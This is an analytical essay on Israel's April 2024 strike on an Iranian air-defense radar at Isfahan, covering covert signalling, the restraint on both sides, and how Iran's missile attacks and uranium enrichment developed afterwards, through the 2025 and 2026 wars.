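| Isfahan research complex | Mostly surface buildings, with tunnels nearby | Damaged four facilities on 13 June and six more structures a week later | More than two dozen cruise missiles at surface buildings, with apparent hits on tunnel entrances |
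| Natanz | Surface plant and buried halls | Destroyed the surface plant and power supply, and seriously damaged the halls | Two MOPs on the main buried plant |
| Fordow | Reportedly at least 80 meters underground | None until 23 June, then access roads and an entrance | Twelve MOPs |

The example's 34 percent looks too pessimistic for Natanz. The IAEA at first saw no sign of a physical attack on the underground halls but later found evidence of direct hits, and Grossi said the damage was serious. Israel could therefore do real harm to at least one buried plant by itself, though the Americans still thought it worth dropping two MOPs there. Israel could not do the same at Fordow. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that Israel had air superiority but lacked bombs that could reach deep facilities.

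In the American raid, six B-2s attacked Fordow and a seventh attacked Natanz. CFR's *US, Israel Attack Iranian Nuclear Targets* puts the whole operation at 125 aircraft. The B-2s dropped the first MOPs ever used in combat, according to *B-2 Pilots Tell the Story of Operation Midnight Hammer* (Gordon, 2026). One pilot said that Israel's attacks on the air defenses had made the mission much safer, and Iran never fired at the bombers. Attacking Fordow, Iran's best-defended plant, therefore took nine days of Israeli strikes on air defenses and other targets, followed by a bomber and a bomb that only the United States has.

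Even then, outsiders could not fully measure the damage from above. FPRI judges that the attacks severely damaged or destroyed both buried plants. But Iran had still not let inspectors return to the bombed sites by September 2026, according to Gulf News' *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran’s deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain*.

### The 2026 campaign

The war that began on 28 February 2026 showed the same difference between getting through air defenses and destroying underground targets. Sam Lair, an analyst writing for FPRI (2026), reports that Israel used Sparrow air-launched ballistic missiles to kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first phase. Israel had probably used the same family of missile at Isfahan, and Khamenei must have been one of the best-protected people in the country. Israel declared air superiority over Tehran a day into the war, according to Jennings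 in *Iran conflict 2026*.

Iran still had some defenses, however. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* credits the United States with air supremacy, a stronger condition in which the enemy can hardly interfere at all, while TWZ calls that a misconception. MiGFlug, a commercial aviation blog and therefore a weaker source, reports that an American F-15E went down over western Iran on 3 April, after some 13,000 sorties. A loss rate that low is compatible with reliable penetration, but it would still matter to a government that hoped to send a few crewed aircraft and get all of them back.

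The campaign added little to what anyone knew about destroying enrichment plants. An analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security, which The Jerusalem Post summarized, found little new damage at the plants that Israel and the United States had bombed in 2025. The two countries focused on sites connected with turning enriched uranium into a weapon.

Pickaxe Mountain is a tunnel complex in granite, two kilometers south of Natanz, where Iran may be preparing to assemble or run centrifuges. Cook (2026), in *What a US nuclear strike on Iran's Pickaxe Mountain could look like*, notes that the United States did not strike it in June 2025 or in the months of attacks that began in February 2026. Estimates put the complex between 80 and 137 meters underground, but CSIS warns that some are based on the piles of excavated rock, which would be about the same size whether the tunnels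 ran downward or sideways.

The fact that a site has not been bombed does not prove that it can't be destroyed. This site was not a priority in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times report, and President Trump has said that attacking it would be no big deal. CSIS thinks the American hesitation probably reflects caution, since even MOPs might not destroy it and the United States has few of them. It suggests that the Pentagon might prefer to collapse the entrances with cruise missiles, as it tried to do at the Isfahan tunnels.

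Closing a site's tunnel entrances blocks access for a while. The Statesman's *Geology as warfare* describes a CNN study of 27 underground missile bases, which found that American and Israeli forces had hit 77 percent of the tunnel entrances visible in its images. Construction equipment was digging out some of them within 48 hours. Fox News' *Iran's hidden mountain nuclear site raises urgent threat* reported that, as of March 2026, the IAEA still believed about 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were in deep tunnels at Isfahan, where Israel had burned the radar two years earlier.

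## How target choice and silence limited the message

Israel took some care to limit the damage at Isfahan, then said nothing publicly about the strike for seven months. Iranian officials had to use the target, the route and the silence to judge how far Israel meant to go. The burned radar was stronger evidence of Israel's reach than any of these was of its intentions.

### A small attack of a familiar kind

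Iran lost one vehicle that it could replace, although CSIS points out that even this was more than Israel had lost on 13 April. In *Israel Planned Bigger Attack on Iran, but Scaled it Back to Avoid War*, Bergman and Kingsley (2024) reported for The New York Times that a second missile, which might have done more damage, exploded in midair. An Israeli official told them that the air force had destroyed it on purpose after the first one hit, to avoid doing too much damage. That would help explain why several missiles left only one burned patch. A Western official thought the missile might have malfunctioned. Iranian officers would have had the same trouble deciding, since a missile destroyed on purpose looks much like one that fails.

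Israel also chose an air base, as Iran had when it aimed at Nevatim. "Israel retaliated where they were attacked," sources said in The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli sources to Post*. The match made the strike easy to see as an answer to Iran's 13 April attack and gave Iran less reason to look for a wider purpose.

Deaths probably mattered more than damage to equipment, because the killing of senior officers in Damascus had started the crisis. Before the strike, a regional source familiar with Israel's thinking told Reuters that Israel would try to minimize or avoid casualties, according to *Israel’s Iran Attack Carefully Calibrated After Internal Splits, US Pressure* (2024), a Reuters reconstruction published by The Algemeiner. Iran's foreign minister said afterwards that nobody had died. Outsiders can't check this, and a government that denied the strike would have been unlikely to announce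 the death of a radar crew, but no evidence of casualties has come out.

Neither the jet nor the missile entered Jordanian airspace, according to a New York Times report summarized in the news digest Daily Alert (2024). Jordan had helped shoot down Iranian weapons the week before, and Western officials said Israel wanted to keep it out of the conflict. A Gulf official had told Reuters that flying F-35s to Iran, or launching missiles from Israel itself, would almost certainly violate a neighbor's airspace and anger Arab states whose friendship Netanyahu wanted. This part of Israel's restraint was therefore meant more for Arab governments than for Iran. It did not extend to Syria. Israel reportedly hit two airfields and a radar battalion there that night, Qutaiba Idlbi writes in *Experts react* (Panikoff, Fontenrose and colleagues, 2024), a collection of comments from the Atlantic Council,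 a Washington research institute.

The attack also partly resembled earlier ones. Israeli officials told Bergman and Kingsley that Israel had sent quadcopters along with the missiles to confuse the air defenses. Small drones had attacked Iranian military sites several times before, and Iran had sometimes said it did not know whose they were. After one such attack on a military workshop in Isfahan, the defense ministry said that it had "caused no disruption," according to Crisis Group, a conflict research organization. CSIS argues that by repeating the visible features of those attacks, Israel avoided giving Iran the sense that it had crossed a new threshold. Firing a long-range missile from outside the country was quite different from those attacks, but Iranian officials could talk about the drones instead. Israel may have planned this, or it may have been a lucky result of using decoys.

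### The guidance-radar argument

CSIS also argues that Israel made the strike look less like the start of a large attack by hitting an engagement radar, the shortest-range radar in Iran's air defenses, instead of a search radar. Iran's search radars still worked, so its commanders could be fairly confident that a large force of Israeli jets was not about to arrive over Natanz. If they had expected a large attack, they would have been under pressure to launch their missiles before Israel destroyed them on the ground.

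If Israel had knocked out the search radars, Iranian commanders would have had to guess what was happening, and they might have had only minutes to decide whether to fire.

But the argument depends on Iran trusting its search radars, and Israel was trying to undermine that trust. Israeli officials told Bergman and Kingsley that they wanted to show Iran that Israel could strike without setting off Iranian air defense batteries. In *Israel's strike on Iran highlights its ability to evade Tehran's air defenses*, Fassihi, Bergman and colleagues report a similar account from Western and Iranian officials, who said Israel meant to show that it could get past the defenses undetected and paralyze them. An Iranian commander who believed this would have taken little reassurance from an empty radar screen.

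The choice of target could also look like preparation for a larger attack. The battery could not guide its missiles without that radar, so an air force that wanted a clear path to Natanz would have good reason to destroy it first. Jewish World News' *An untold story of the Iran war* reports that the Israeli air force had set up a small team, mostly reservists, a year earlier, six months before October 2023, to work out how to win air superiority over Iran. Military intelligence gave the team a growing list of Iranian battery locations. Israel had also attacked Syrian air defenses earlier that night, as it might have done before sending many more aircraft.

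CSIS accepts that damage to air defenses can look like a prelude to something worse. I think the attack's small scale and the quiet that followed probably reassured Iran more than the type of radar did.

An opening attack has to be large because the attacker can surprise the defenders only once. Israel began the June 2025 war with a large attack, but in April 2024 it hit one vehicle and did not attack the aircraft at the same base or the missiles Iran would have used to retaliate. Each hour without another strike made a larger raid less likely, regardless of which radar Israel had hit. The type of radar could have mattered in the first few minutes, when Iranian commanders had little other information, but their crews were also firing at something over Tabriz then, which would not have made the situation clearer.

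Over a longer period the choice of radar was not reassuring at all, since it left Natanz less well defended.

### Why neither government admitted to a strike

Non-acknowledgement, meaning the attacker's silence about an attack or the victim's denial of it, lowers the pressure to respond. Al-Monitor (2024), a Middle East news site, described both official and unofficial Israel as "cloaked in silence" on the morning of the strike. Israel usually says nothing about its attacks in Iran, and The Jerusalem Post's sources said it would not accept responsibility this time "for strategic reasons."

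*Secret Wars*, a 2018 book about covert military intervention by the political scientist Austin Carson, gives the best-known account of why such silence can suit both sides. One of its cases is the Korean War. According to *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, a review of the book by Winter-Levy (2019), American intelligence agencies had concluded by early 1952 that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved, with more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. Washington could have embarrassed Moscow by revealing this, but kept it secret for decades.

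Carson argues that both governments wanted to keep the war limited, and that publicity would have made this harder in two ways. Hawks at home would have demanded retaliation once they knew that Soviet and American pilots were shooting at each other. Each government might also have taken exposure as a sign that the other no longer cared about keeping the war small. Carson borrows a comparison with the theater from the sociologist Erving Goffman. In E-International Relations' interview *Austin Carson* (2019), he describes a frontstage that everyone can see and a backstage where only the rival governments can see each other's actions. A government that keeps an attack backstage shows its rival that it is willing to fight but does not want a public contest.

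Israel's silence made it easier for Iran not to act on a threat it had just made. On 18 April, Foreign Minister Hossein Amir-Abdollahian said Iran would answer any Israeli retaliation immediately and "at a maximum level." If Israel had claimed the next day's strike, he would have had to carry out the threat or back down in public. Instead, he told NBC News that "what happened last night was not a strike." He said Iran would respond if Israel took decisive action "and this is proven to us," which left Iran to decide what counted as proof.

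A spokesman for Iran's space agency said there had been no air attack from outside the country, and some other officials blamed "infiltrators" instead of Israel. An Iranian official told Reuters that there were signs of a launch from inside Iran, which the agency noted could remove the need to retaliate. Israeli sources said the Iranians were also calling it an explosion at a factory. These accounts aren't very consistent, but none of them described a foreign air attack for which Iran could retaliate.

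The drone story had a drawback for Iran's leaders because it implied that the attack came from inside the country. Kirsten Fontenrose, a former White House official, argues in the Atlantic Council collection that such an attack should worry them more than one from abroad. But they apparently found the presence of foreign agents, which Iranians had heard about before, easier to admit than a failure of the S-300.

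Iran's denial helped Israel in turn. If Iran had called the strike an act of war, Israel would have had to prepare for another barrage and might have been tempted to attack the launchers first. Instead, Iranian officials mocked the drones, and commercial flights soon resumed. Israel's leaders could see within hours that a reply was unlikely.

Carson wrote about long covert campaigns by outside powers in limited wars, so Isfahan is not quite the kind of case he had in mind. He says in the interview that governments often have other reasons for keeping isolated raids secret. He came closer to a case like Isfahan in a later exchange with his critics in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, which Goddard (2020) introduced. There he cited recent episodes between Iran and the United States in which observers could read a covert response as a wish to calm things down and an open one as an invitation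 to a bigger fight.

A government may also keep its first move covert to put a rival off guard before a larger one, according to a review of the book from the Hudson Institute, a Washington research group. Iran therefore could not treat Israel's silence as proof that nothing more was coming.

### Leaks and a one-word post

The silence outside official statements ended within hours, when American officials told reporters that Israel had carried out the strike. This annoyed Israeli sources, who said the Americans could have stayed silent and "preserved Iran's dignity," according to *Jerusalem Post: Iran downplays consequences of Israeli strike*, the Bulgarian news agency BGNES's summary of the newspaper's report.

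The complaint is a little hard to take seriously, because sources also told The Jerusalem Post what Iran was supposed to conclude: "we could have done worse right here." Israeli officials then described the missiles, the drones and the abandoned plans to The New York Times. But Iran could dismiss an anonymous briefing as rumor or enemy propaganda without having to reply to anyone in particular, which would have been harder if the prime minister had announced the strike.

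Itamar Ben-Gvir, the national security minister who had wanted a crushing blow, posted a single word of Hebrew slang that news outlets translated as "weak" or "feeble." Iranian media covered it heavily. Opposition leader Yair Lapid said that Ben-Gvir had managed to "mock and shame Israel from Tehran to Washington." The post made Israel's silence harder to maintain, since a minister would have no reason to call the attack weak unless Israel had carried it out. But it also supported Iran's claim that nothing much had happened. It probably hurt Israel's effort to look strong more than it weakened Iran's excuse for not retaliating.

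Jessica Weeks, one of the critics in Goddard's roundtable, had already pointed out that a leader who acts in secret can look passive to hawks at home, especially in a democracy. Carson answers that a covert operation can still help prevent escalation after the press reports it, though less effectively, and that the coverage can reassure those hawks that their leader is doing something. The Israeli briefings may have served this purpose, though they evidently did not satisfy Ben-Gvir.

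### What Tehran knew and what it had to admit

Israel could demonstrate its capability to Iran's commanders and still leave enough public doubt for Iran's government to save face, because the commanders and the public had different information. The commanders had the burned vehicle, its crew's reports and perhaps pieces of the missile, so they did not need Israel to tell them what had hit it. The public had blurry satellite images, statements from unnamed officials and state television, whose reporters broadcast from a calm square and a historic bridge in Isfahan.

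In the same roundtable, Dan Reiter asks why a denial should matter when nearly everyone knows it is false. Part of the answer is that admitting something has consequences that knowing it does not. Under international law, for example, Winter-Levy notes that acts a state refuses to admit can't serve as evidence of how states interpret their obligations. Politics in Tehran may work in a similar way. An Iranian hard-liner who wanted revenge would have had to contradict his own government about whether there had been an attack before he could ask why it had not responded.

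Winter-Levy also complains that Carson says too little about commercial satellites, which make covert attacks much harder to hide. Sharp images of the damage at Isfahan were public within days, but Iran neither changed its account nor fired back. This fits Carson's view that an open secret can still help keep a conflict small.

Iran's decision not to retaliate also fits a simpler explanation: Iran did not want another round and would have found some way to avoid one. Its mission to the United Nations had already called the matter concluded, and Russia's foreign minister said on the day of the strike that Moscow had told Israel that Iran was not seeking escalation. In that case, the denial gave Iran a convenient way to stop but was not why it stopped. One crisis can't settle which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

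Silence also limited what Israel could ask for. The Jerusalem Post wrote that the strike might deter another barrage and stop Iran from moving forward with its nuclear program. Iran could understand the first demand without explanation, but Israel could hardly spell out the second while pretending it had not attacked.

It is also uncertain how far a covert attack shows willingness to make an open one. Carson and Yarhi-Milo, in *Covert Communication*, argue that governments can send credible messages through covert action. Such action costs money they can't recover, risks escalation and may cause trouble at home, so a government that cares little about an issue is less likely to try it. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, objects that open action usually involves more of all three, so a rival might see secrecy as a sign of weakness. She adds that the covert interventions in Carson and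 Yarhi-Milo's case studies seem mainly to show that the state was willing to intervene covertly. Israel had shown that it would burn a radar and keep quiet, but not necessarily that it would openly bomb Natanz and accept the war that might follow.

### Why Israel held back

Israeli officials said afterwards that they had designed the strike to make a point without publicly humiliating Iran. That is plausible, but their first plan was a large offensive. According to Bergman and Kingsley, the military chief of staff and the head of the air force presented it to the war cabinet on 12 April, before Iran had fired anything. Israel would have bombed several military targets across Iran, including some near Tehran, and could have begun as soon as Iran's first drones took off. Support for a strong response had grown that week as Israeli intelligence raised its estimate of the coming attack from at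 most 10 ballistic missiles to 60.

Iran then fired more than 100 missiles, but the defense worked so well that there was less need for a quick response. Some officials also doubted that Israel should turn its attention from defense while missiles were still arriving. Biden telephoned Netanyahu, told him to "take the win," and said the United States would not take part in an attack on Iran. After the call, Netanyahu opposed immediate retaliation, and the next day his government began telling allies that its response would be more contained.

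American pressure mattered but had limits. Foreign governments kept urging Israel not to respond at all, without success. They then indicated they could accept a strike that let Iran move on without losing face. A regional intelligence source told Reuters that Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were also pressing for restraint.

Israel was already fighting Hamas in Gaza and trading fire with Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed militia in Lebanon, whose attacks had driven more than 60,000 Israelis from their homes in the north. Carmiel Arbit of the Atlantic Council suggests that Israel's leaders lacked the appetite, and possibly the ability, to fight on another serious front. Israel had planned to strike Iran on the night of Monday 15 April but called off the attack. Bergman and Kingsley attribute this to fear that Hezbollah would step up its attacks, while the Algemeiner's Reuters report puts more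 weight on divisions in the cabinet and warnings from abroad.

By that Monday, according to the same report, the war cabinet had ruled out strikes on nuclear sites because destroying them would almost certainly provoke a regional war. This is the best evidence that some of the restraint was Israel's own choice. The evidence is weaker for Fordow, because Israel had no bomb that could destroy it.

These explanations are compatible. Pressure from allies, the successful defense and the war in Lebanon explain fairly well why the strike was small. They don't explain why Israel chose a radar that protected Natanz over an equally small target elsewhere. The officials' account of a deliberate message explains that choice more convincingly. But everyone who spoke to reporters had something to gain. Israeli officials could present a reduced plan as finesse, and American officials could take credit for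 reducing it.

The reason for Israel's restraint matters because Iran wanted to know whether Israel's aims were limited, meaning that they stopped short of destroying Iran's government, forces or most valued assets. Suppose an Iranian official thought this was 50 percent likely before the strike. That figure and the others in the table are invented.

| | Without outside pressure | With heavy outside pressure |
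|---|---|---|
| Chance of a small strike if Israel's aims are limited | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of a small strike if its aims are wider | 20% | 70% |
| Belief in limited aims after a small strike | 80% | 56% |

Without pressure to hold back, an Israel with limited aims is four times as likely to launch a small strike as one with wider aims, so the official learns a lot from it. Under heavy pressure, even an Israel with wider aims would probably hold back, so he learns very little from a small strike. He would do better to watch Washington and the Lebanese border for signs that the pressure is easing.

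Biden's pressure also makes the strike more informative about Israel's resolve, because he had asked Netanyahu not to respond and Israel attacked anyway. O'Rourke describes a similar idea in Carson and Yarhi-Milo's work, which is that when observers know a government can't easily take stronger action, they compare what it did with doing nothing. An Iranian official who thought the strike was small largely because of Biden should therefore have been more worried about what Israel would do once it was less constrained.

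In early January 2025, an Israeli official met Ron Dermer, the strategic affairs minister, and a week later the military chief of staff. He left the meetings convinced that an attack on Iran was only a matter of time, according to *The untold story of the Iran war* (Ilnai, 2025). By then, Israel and Hezbollah had agreed to a ceasefire, and Biden was about to leave office.

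## What Iran did after the strike

Officials and analysts have said Israel had three aims in the Isfahan strike: to end the April exchange without leaving Iran's attack unanswered, to deter Iran from firing at Israel again, and to make Iran more cautious about its nuclear program. The exchange ended the day of the strike, but less than six months later Iran fired more ballistic missiles at Israel than it had in April. By June 2025 Iran also had more than three times as much uranium close to weapons grade as in May 2024.

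Iran may not have taken these steps because of the strike. It had begun or announced some of them before 19 April, and it took others after much bigger shocks. The best way to judge the strike's effect is to compare what Iran did with what it would probably have done if Israel had not hit the radar.

### The end of the April exchange

Iran did not retaliate for the Isfahan strike. In the United States Institute of Peace discussion *Israeli Strike on Iran* (October 2024), Barron and Nada write that both sides seemed to consider the matter settled and returned to the shadow war they had fought before 1 April. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists a week after the strike, Dolzikova and Savill (2024) saw both governments looking for a way out that let them claim victory.

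Iran had already called the matter closed on 14 April, five days before Israel struck. If Israel had done nothing, the exchange would very probably have ended there. Israel managed to hit back without restarting it, which was still worth something given what Iran's foreign minister had threatened the day before the strike.

It is hard to tell how much Israel's reach contributed to Iran's restraint, because leaders frightened by the burned radar would have behaved much like leaders who simply wanted the exchange to end. Iran's leaders had also denied the strike, so they could hardly explain in public why they were not retaliating.

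### The missile attack of 1 October 2024

The quiet between the two countries lasted 103 days, until an explosion in Tehran on 31 July killed Ismail Haniyeh, the head of Hamas's political bureau, a few hours after a senior Hezbollah commander was killed in Beirut. Observers attributed the explosion to Israeli intelligence. Iran's supreme leader promised "harsh punishment," but two months passed without an attack. Barron and Nada suggest that Iran waited because of the prospect of a ceasefire in Gaza.

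In September Israel began an air offensive in Lebanon. On 27 September it killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in Beirut, along with Abbas Nilforoushan, a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

Iran attacked Israel on 1 October 2024, 165 days after the Isfahan strike. The Israeli military counted about 200 ballistic missiles, while Barron and Nada put the number at about 180. In its April attack, Iran had fired about 120 and, by its own account, given its neighbors 72 hours' notice. In October it reportedly gave Arab governments only a few hours.

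Between 20 and 32 missiles hit the area of the Nevatim air base, damaging a hangar and a taxiway. Others landed at a second air base and near the headquarters of Israel's foreign intelligence service in Tel Aviv. Debris killed a Palestinian man in Jericho, and an Israeli man died of a heart attack. On these figures, at least one missile in ten reached the Nevatim area alone, whereas in April roughly one in thirteen got through anywhere. Israel's choices may explain part of the difference, since some analysts thought it had saved its expensive interceptors for targets that would cost more to repair than a runway.

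If Israel meant the Isfahan strike to prevent another direct attack, it failed. Even so, Iran may have needed much more provocation to attack after the strike than before it. Iran retaliated for the Damascus raid within two weeks, but it waited two months after Haniyeh was killed in its own capital, and fired only after Israel had also killed Nasrallah and a Guards general. The delay is the best evidence that some deterrent effect lasted into the summer, but the ceasefire talks explain it about as well, and Iran may also have needed time to prepare a more effective attack than the one in April.

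Israel had also weakened its own threat. Iran had held back since April, and then the explosion killed a guest of its government in Tehran. Any assurance Israel had implied may have covered only Iran's nuclear sites, which Israel had still not bombed. But Israel never said publicly what any such assurance covered, and Iran's leaders could reasonably conclude that holding back had not made them safer.

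Iran again aimed mainly at military and intelligence targets, though its missiles also damaged a school and about 100 homes. This choice of targets showed some restraint, but Iran had chosen similar ones on 13 April, before the Isfahan strike, so the strike can't explain that restraint.

### The stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent

The best measure of Iran's nuclear caution is its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. The IAEA reported the size of this stock every quarter until the war of June 2025. PBS News reported in May 2024 that, by the agency's standard, about 42 kilograms of this uranium is enough for one bomb if enriched further.

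| Date | Stock at 60 percent (kg) | Change (kg) | Events since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2023 | 128.3 | | |
| 10 February 2024 | 121.5 | −6.8 | Iran diluted 31.8 kg |
| 11 May 2024 | 142.1 | +20.6 | Damascus raid, Iran's April attack, Isfahan strike |
| August 2024 | 164.7 | +22.6 | Killing of Haniyeh |
| 26 October 2024 | 182.3 | +17.6 | Killing of Nasrallah, Iran's October attack |
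| February 2025 | 274.8 | +92.5 | Israel's October strikes, IAEA censure of Iran |
| 17 May 2025 | 408.6 | +133.8 | Talks between Iran and the United States |
| Eve of the June 2025 war | 440.9 | +32.3 | IAEA board finds Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations |

Iran's production of highly enriched uranium slowed slightly around the time of the strike, although its stock went from shrinking to growing. According to the IAEA (2024) report of 26 February, Iran made 25.0 kilograms between late October and 10 February, or 7.1 kilograms a month. The stock fell in that period only because Iran mixed 31.8 kilograms with less enriched uranium. The IAEA (2024) report of 27 May gives production of 19.3 kilograms for the next three months, or 6.4 kilograms a month.

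The strike can't explain much of the decline either, because Israel hit the radar on day 69 of a 91-day period. Iran's production had also varied a good deal before the strike. Daily Sabah (2024) reported that Iran had made less than 7 kilograms in the quarter before October 2023.

The following months are a better test. From 11 May to 26 October 2024 the stock grew by 40.2 kilograms, and Iran also diluted 5.9 kilograms soon after 11 May. If it diluted no more than that, it was producing about 8.2 kilograms a month, slightly more than in the winter before the strike. These figures show no sign that the strike frightened Iran into slowing down, or that it backfired by prompting a sharp increase.

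The sharp increase in Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% came later. PBS News (2024) reported 182.3 kilograms in late October, and by March 2025 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was reporting 275 kilograms, according to Iran International's *Iran is only non-nuclear armed state enriching uranium to 60%, IAEA says* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported 408.6 kilograms for mid-May. The stock therefore grew by about 33 kilograms a month from late October to mid-May, four times the earlier rate. Just before the war, Iran had enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure, up from three in May 2024.

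This increase had a much more immediate trigger than the Isfahan strike. When Grossi visited Iran in November 2024, the government offered to stop adding to its 60 percent stock if the IAEA's board did not pass a resolution censuring it (Murphy, 2024, *Iran Offers to Cap Sensitive Uranium Stock as IAEA Resolution Looms*, Reuters). Grossi told the board that month that he had discussed the idea in Tehran on 14 November (IAEA, 2024). On 16 November, inspectors saw Iran preparing to stop. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) thought that Iran could easily reverse the step, and that it would make little difference to how quickly Iran could produce material for a bomb. The board censured Iran anyway, and the stock then grew faster than ever.

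The censure was probably not the only reason. Israel had just bombed Iran's air defenses and missile factories, Hezbollah had lost most of its leaders, and Iran may have wanted a larger stock to bargain with once talks with Washington resumed. Still, the November offer shows that Iran would at least discuss a limit when asked for a specific one, with a decision date and something in return, whereas Israel made no such proposal with the Isfahan strike.

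Most of Iran's nuclear expansion also came before any of these events. USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* dates Iran's first breaches of the 2015 nuclear deal to July 2019, a year after President Trump withdrew from it. Iran moved gradually at first, then faster after its leading nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, was assassinated in November 2020. Iran then passed a law restricting inspections, so an attack meant to weaken the program had already led to less outside control over it.

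### Talk of a change in nuclear doctrine

Iran has long denied that it wants nuclear weapons. In 2024 several Iranian officials suggested that this could change, but some of the talk began too early to be a reaction to the Isfahan strike. Iran International reported in February that the IAEA was worried about public statements in Iran about the country's technical ability to make nuclear weapons.

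The threat most often linked to the April crisis also came before the strike. On 18 April Ahmad Haghtalab, the Guards general responsible for protecting nuclear sites, said that Iran might revise its nuclear doctrine if Israel threatened to attack those sites. Dolzikova and Savill mention a threat of this kind without dating it, and because their essay appeared on 26 April, readers could easily mistake the threat for a response to the strike.

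In May 2024, the month after the strike, Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to the supreme leader, said Iran had not decided to build a nuclear bomb but would have "no choice but to change our military doctrine" if Iran's existence were threatened. By October, according to Barron and Nada, hard-liners in parliament had increasingly repeated his warning.

Kharrazi may have had Isfahan in mind, but his condition was a threat to Iran's existence, and losing one radar did not threaten that. The general had set a condition that was easier to meet. The two men held different posts, so the contrast may mean little, but it doesn't suggest that Iran lowered its threshold for building a bomb after the strike.

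Such statements also committed Iran to nothing, and they were useful for discouraging an attack whether or not it meant to build a weapon. The enrichment figures are better evidence of its intentions, because the enriched uranium took months to produce and exposed Iran to sanctions and bombing.

### The argument that weakness would push Iran toward a bomb

Dolzikova and Savill warned in April 2024 that a demonstration of Israel's reach could backfire. Iran had three main ways to deter its enemies: allied militias, missiles and drones, and a nuclear program advanced enough that an invader would have to worry about Iran quickly building a weapon. After the Damascus raid and the failure of the April salvo, the first two looked weak. If Iran's leaders lost confidence in their other defenses, the nuclear program would become more valuable to them.

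Dolzikova and Savill thought that a strike on ordinary military targets might lead Iran's leaders to the same conclusion as an attack on a nuclear site. They also pointed out that Iran had responded to earlier sabotage by rebuilding the damaged sites, protecting them better and expanding uranium enrichment.

They described a danger that Iran might rush to build a weapon if it expected an attack, and that Israel might attack first if it expected the rush. Israel could strike within days or weeks, while Iran would probably need several months to a year to build a usable weapon. An Iranian government that understood this would want to hide its first steps, which would give Israel more reason to worry about work it could not detect.

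Short of building a bomb, Iran could enrich uranium to 90 percent or leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to admit inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency's reports up to June 2025 describe a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not 90. In November 2026 the agency was still reporting on Iran under the treaty's inspection agreement, though Iran was refusing most inspections.

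Their prediction about the direction of events was more accurate. Iran accumulated far more near-weapons-grade uranium, and Israel attacked before Iran could go further. They also expected Israel to be readier to bomb the program if Trump returned to the White House, and the attack came within five months of his inauguration.

But the timing suggests that the Isfahan strike played only a small part in this. If the loss of the radar had alarmed Iran's leaders into moving closer to a weapon, production should have risen in the summer of 2024, but it barely did. It rose steeply after October, by which time Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader and bombed air defenses in several provinces. Weakness could have made the nuclear program more attractive, but only once Iran had lost much more than one radar. The dispute over the censure would explain the rise equally well.

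### How long the restraint lasted

On 26 October 2024 Israel responded to Iran's missile attack by striking 20 sites, including air defenses and missile factories. Unlike in April, it publicly acknowledged the strike. It spared the main nuclear and energy facilities, though American and Israeli officials later said that one building it destroyed had housed nuclear weapons research. Iran reported five deaths, said it had the right to respond, and did not fire at Israel again until June 2025.

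Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, 420 days after the Isfahan strike, which had spared them. The United States joined on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later. According to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of an IAEA report, Iran's president signed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation with the agency.

The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader in the opening strikes, so Israel's aims plainly now extended to the government itself. Iran fired missiles at Israel and several Gulf states the same day. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that this war, too, has included attacks on nuclear facilities.

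Hilotin, Borbon and colleagues (2026) report in *Live updates* that the most intense fighting wound down in April 2026, but that Iran was still attacking Israel in early June, when it announced a halt. On 2 December, CBS News' *Live Updates* described a stalemate after nine months of war. The US Navy was blockading Iran's ports, Trump said he no longer needed an agreement, and Iranian officials said they had plans to break the blockade.

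IBC World News' *Trump delays decision on new Iran strikes* reports that Israel has been pressing for another round of joint airstrikes and that Trump has said he will decide after 1 January. After two wars and the death of its supreme leader, Iran's government is still threatening to retaliate. Gulf News' *Middle East conflict* (2026) reports that Iran has threatened to strike AI data centers that American companies are developing in the region if the United States resumes its attacks.

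Outsiders know less about the nuclear program than they did before the June 2025 bombing. Inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily until then. Now they can't say where the 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium are or in what condition, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi said in the autumn that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed sites, Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports. But the agency is "increasingly concerned" about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 and has never let it inspect, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

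### What one case can show

Iran did not retaliate for the April attack on its soil, which is the outcome that best fits the strike having succeeded. Iran also held back after 26 October 2024, when Israel hit 20 sites, killed people and announced the attack. Either the April strike's small size and Israel's silence about it mattered less than they seemed to at the time, or Iran held back for different reasons each time. By late October, Iran had lost much of its air defense and some of its equipment for making missile fuel, and Barron and Nada thought it might be unwilling to risk a more damaging Israeli attack.

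Iran's missile attack on 1 October is consistent with the Isfahan strike having failed as a deterrent. Iran's leaders knew by then that Israel could hit Isfahan with a missile, and they attacked anyway. Whatever fear the strike created was weaker than the pressure to respond after Israel killed Haniyeh and Nasrallah. The strike may still have had some deterrent effect, since Iran may have considered other attacks that summer and dropped them, but nobody outside Tehran knows.

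Iran also kept enriching uranium after the strike, with output close to what it had been before. This shows at most that the strike didn't help curb enrichment, because Iran would almost certainly have continued without it. Iran had already been enriching for years despite sanctions, sabotage and assassinations.

Iran had no nuclear bomb by June 2025, as Israel wanted, but that is weak evidence that the strike worked. American intelligence agencies already believed in April 2024 that Iran was not working on a weapon. Iran had stayed just short of one for years and would probably have done so through 2024 even if Israel had not struck the radar at Isfahan.

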